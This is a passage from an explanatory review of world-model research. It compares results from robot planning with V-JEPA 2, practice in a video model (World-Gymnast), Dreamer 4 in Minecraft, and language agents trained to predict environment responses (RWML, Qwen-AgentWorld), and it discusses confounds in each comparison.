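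A large system with a world model usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may have more parameters or have trained on far more data, and either could explain a higher success rate. The most informative trials therefore compare the same network before and after it practises in a world model or learns to predict.

### Planning in unfamiliar laboratories

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a joint-embedding model whose encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to Zidan and colleagues. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures, and training used no rewards or task labels. To set a task, the researchers give the robot an image of the goal. The robot plans in latent space, as LeWorldModel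 does, and replans after every action.

They tested the planner on a familiar type of arm in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. The baseline was Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot trajectories and then fine-tuned by imitation learning on all of DROID. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 planner |
|---|---|---|
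| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on far more video than Octo, though Octo was trained on far more robot data, so the planner's lead could come from better vision as well as from planning. The figures are also rough, with only 20 trials per task. For example, the planner did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

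Training a large model on a lot of video was not enough to produce a good planner. The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, after fine-tuning it on DROID. In the second laboratory, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidates per search round. More computation might have narrowed the performance gap.

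These trials hardly tested long rollouts. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied images of two intermediate steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way each action will move the arm.

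### Practising in a video model

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a world model. They started from OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. After it had been trained on demonstrations, they trained it further by having it act in WorldGym, a 600-million-parameter video model that predicts what the camera will show after each action.

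Practice needs only a starting image and an instruction. The policy makes eight imagined attempts of up to 40 steps, and the vision-language model GPT-4o gives each one a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt k is

Aₖ = ( rₖ − average reward of the eight ) / standard deviation of the eight

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, the method discards them because there is nothing to compare.

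The policy practised 17 tasks. Sharma and colleagues then tested it on four other tasks with a real WidowX arm, in five runs of ten attempts per task. They compared it with three baselines: one that learned only from demonstrations, one that also imitated its own successful attempts in the world model, and one that practised in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Imitating imagined successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
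|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The size of the policy can't explain these differences, because the policies in all four columns start from the same network. The world model was also trained on the same collection of robot data as the original policy. But GPT-4o's judgements gave the practising policy knowledge that the policy trained only on demonstrations lacked. The policy that imitated imagined successes had the same judge and the same amount of imagined experience, but it improved little, so the benefit depended on reinforcement learning.

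SIMPLER contained copies of all four test tasks, which should have favoured the policy trained there. But that policy succeeded so rarely at first that Sharma and colleagues had to give it partial rewards. The two training conditions therefore differed in their rewards as well as their environments.

Some test tasks were also newer to the policy than others. Five of the 17 practice tasks involved an eggplant and none involved a drawer. The large gains came on the two eggplant tasks, while one drawer task improved by 18 points and the other did not improve. The policy seems to have learned mainly to handle a familiar object in a new scene.

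A world model also lets a policy practise in the test scene before acting there. Further practice in the model, using only the first image and the instruction for each test task, raised real-world success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but generally made the policy worse at other tasks. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on about 100 real attempts per task, and practice in the updated model raised success at closing the drawer to 95%.

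They also added distracting objects to the starting images, or added new instructions. These changes raised success on the practice tasks from 74% to 78% and 81%, but success was measured only inside the world model, where a policy can also score by exploiting the model's errors.

### Minecraft from recorded play

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to look for diamonds in Minecraft without letting it play the game during training. Its 2-billion-parameter world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A policy then learned to imitate the recordings, and a reward head learned to recognize when the player had completed a task. Finally, the policy practised in play simulated by the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour.

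Hafner and colleagues trained the policy on recordings of successful tasks, but they trained the dynamics on recordings drawn evenly from the whole dataset to keep the model from predicting success too readily.

The agents played 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a newly generated Minecraft world with the usual rules. Dreamer 4, guided towards diamonds by a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks, made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation policy based on the vision-language model Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes and never found diamonds. VPT, an older imitation policy trained on 270,000 hours of web video, rarely got further than making sticks.

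Two comparisons indicate that Dreamer 4's advantage came from both learning to predict video and practicing in imagination. Before any practice in imagination, its policy already imitated better than the one based on Gemma 3, which had trained on much more data, apparently because learning to predict Minecraft video had produced more useful representations. Practice in imagination then made the agent more successful and faster, with larger improvements on harder items. The main network stayed frozen during this practice and the agent received no new recordings, so neither a larger network nor more data explains the second improvement.

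The study did not include a model-free agent trained on the same rewards. Imitation can't make full use of rewards, so part of the gain from imagination may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from having a model.

Hafner and colleagues also tested whether what the model learned about actions in one setting carried over to others. They trained a model on video from Minecraft's three regions, the Overworld, the Nether and the End, which look very different, but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. In the other two regions, it achieved 76% or 80% of the improvement that a model gains from having all the actions, depending on the measure of image similarity. The model still needed video of those regions. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether poorly.

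People playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, they completed five. When a player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built, which suggests that it predicted what players usually do next rather than the effect of the action.

### Robot policies built on video models

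Some robot policies use a pretrained video model without comparing the predicted outcomes of different actions. One approach generates a video of the task and then infers the actions from it. *TAPESTRY* (2026) points out that errors compound over these two stages and that generating video is too slow for real-time control. Video Prediction Policy and mimic-video avoid this by feeding the video model's internal representations to a smaller network that chooses actions. According to *W2A* (2026), Cosmos Policy instead generates actions, future states and values together.

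Other methods don't need to generate video while the robot acts. TAPESTRY trains one network on video alone, on video with actions, and on actions alone, so it can output actions directly. TAPESTRY reports that the network handled new objects, movements and multi-step tasks on a real two-armed robot. W2A uses the video model as a teacher during training, then discards it. Improvements in such systems provide little evidence about planning.

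*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) tested a newer policy of this type on a real ALOHA robot, without further training, in ten categories of tasks. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, compared with 40.0% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and 20.5% for Fast-WAM, another policy built on a video model. One video-based policy did better than π0.5 and the other did worse, so having a video model was clearly not enough to outperform it.

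According to the paper, earlier video-based policies often predict unreliable movements in unfamiliar scenes, which leads to wrong actions, and adding action components to a pretrained video model can damage its ability to generalize. The paper's method first adapts the video model to predict short stretches of the future, then compresses it to make each prediction in one step. The three policies differ in pretraining as well as design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from better prediction.

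### Language agents that learn to predict

For a language agent, an action might be a command or a message, and the environment's response is usually more text. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, a method that trains an agent to predict this response, without rewarding it for completing tasks. The agent first records its own actions and the environment's responses. It then reasons about each recorded action and writes the response it expects. A separate network converts the prediction and the real response into vectors, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise.

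The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the household environment, and an 8-billion-parameter model in τ²-Bench, where the agent uses software tools to help simulated customers. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar conditions | ALFWorld, out of distribution | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 6.8% | 31.9% |
| Prediction | 34.4% | 29.2% | 38.8% |
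| Task reward | 82.1% | 79.2% | 38.0% |
| Prediction, then task reward | 86.7% | 90.1% | 43.7% |

Training an agent on prediction before training it on task rewards helped more out of distribution (10.9 points) than in familiar ALFWorld conditions (4.6 points). The agent trained on both scored 87.9% overall in ALFWorld, compared with 82.5% for an agent that imitated experts. The two agents tied in τ²-Bench.

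This study controls for data and size unusually well. With the same data and training budget but a reward only for correct formatting, success hardly changed, at 15.1% in ALFWorld and 32.2% in τ²-Bench. How the agent learned to predict also mattered. Training it to reproduce the exact wording of responses lowered overall success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%, whereas invalid tool calls in τ²-Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8% after RWML.

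The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applied the same idea to a 35-billion-parameter model and more kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and software projects. Training on single predictions, without tool use, improved the model on all seven benchmarks of multi-step tasks. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 33.4 to 46.2 on the search benchmark WideSearch, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL v4, which tests function calling. The team counts BFCL v4 as outside the training domains, though one of those domains was responses to tool calls.

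The predictions the agent stated in its reasoning on Terminal-Bench were right 69.9% of the time before this training and 78.3% after. That fits the team's explanation that the agent had learned to check actions mentally before taking them. But the team reports no control like RWML's formatting reward, so more practice at reasoning could also have contributed.

Some of what the model learned was probably general in this sense. In another experiment, training only on terminal sessions raised the quality of predictions for search engines by 11.8 points. The Qwen Team attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond. But terminal sessions can teach a model little about the contents of web pages, and the improvement began within ten training steps, so it may come more from learning how to reason about a response than from learning new dynamics.

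### Language agents that practise in a simulator

The Qwen Team also used its larger, 397-billion-parameter model as a simulator in which the 35-billion-parameter agent could practise. With ordinary simulation, the agent's tool-use scores changed little, falling from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon and rising from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. The team then gave the simulator more detail about the hidden state of each environment and told it to cause difficulties, such as errors or incomplete results. With these changes, the scores rose to 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark.

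For search tasks, the simulator generated fictional worlds, so the agent could not answer from memory. It also left complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open pages. The agent's WideSearch score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a real search engine. The simulator-trained agent opened more pages per task than before training, while the one trained on real searches opened fewer.

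Simulated practice therefore beat real practice at least partly because it made the task harder, much as an agent trained in a more random imagined version of Doom played the real game better. Shortening the results of a real search engine might have taught the same habit, but the team did not test this. In the tool-use experiments, the agent may also have picked up knowledge from the simulator, which was more than ten times its size.

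### Stronger and weaker base models

In τ²-Bench, RWML substantially improved the stronger base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but helped Qwen2.5-7B only a little. The researchers suggest that an agent needs some reasoning ability before it can use knowledge of what will happen to make better decisions. Task difficulty matters too, since Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 20 points in the simpler ALFWorld.

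A weak agent also collects poor data. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions were invalid. RWML normally filters out most easy-to-predict transitions. Without this filter, the invalid actions dominated training and success fell to 2.9%. Training on only valid scripted actions instead of the agent's own experience prevented the collapse, so poor data was the cause.

By contrast, practice in Qwen-AgentWorld's simulator helped the smaller agent more. On WideSearch, the 35-billion-parameter agent gained 16.3 points and the 397-billion-parameter agent gained only 3.9, though the larger one started at 70.1 and had less room to improve. The kind of training may also matter, because an agent in a simulator earns rewards for completing tasks and so learns directly which actions work. An agent trained only to predict has to work out how to use its predictions, which is harder for a weak model.
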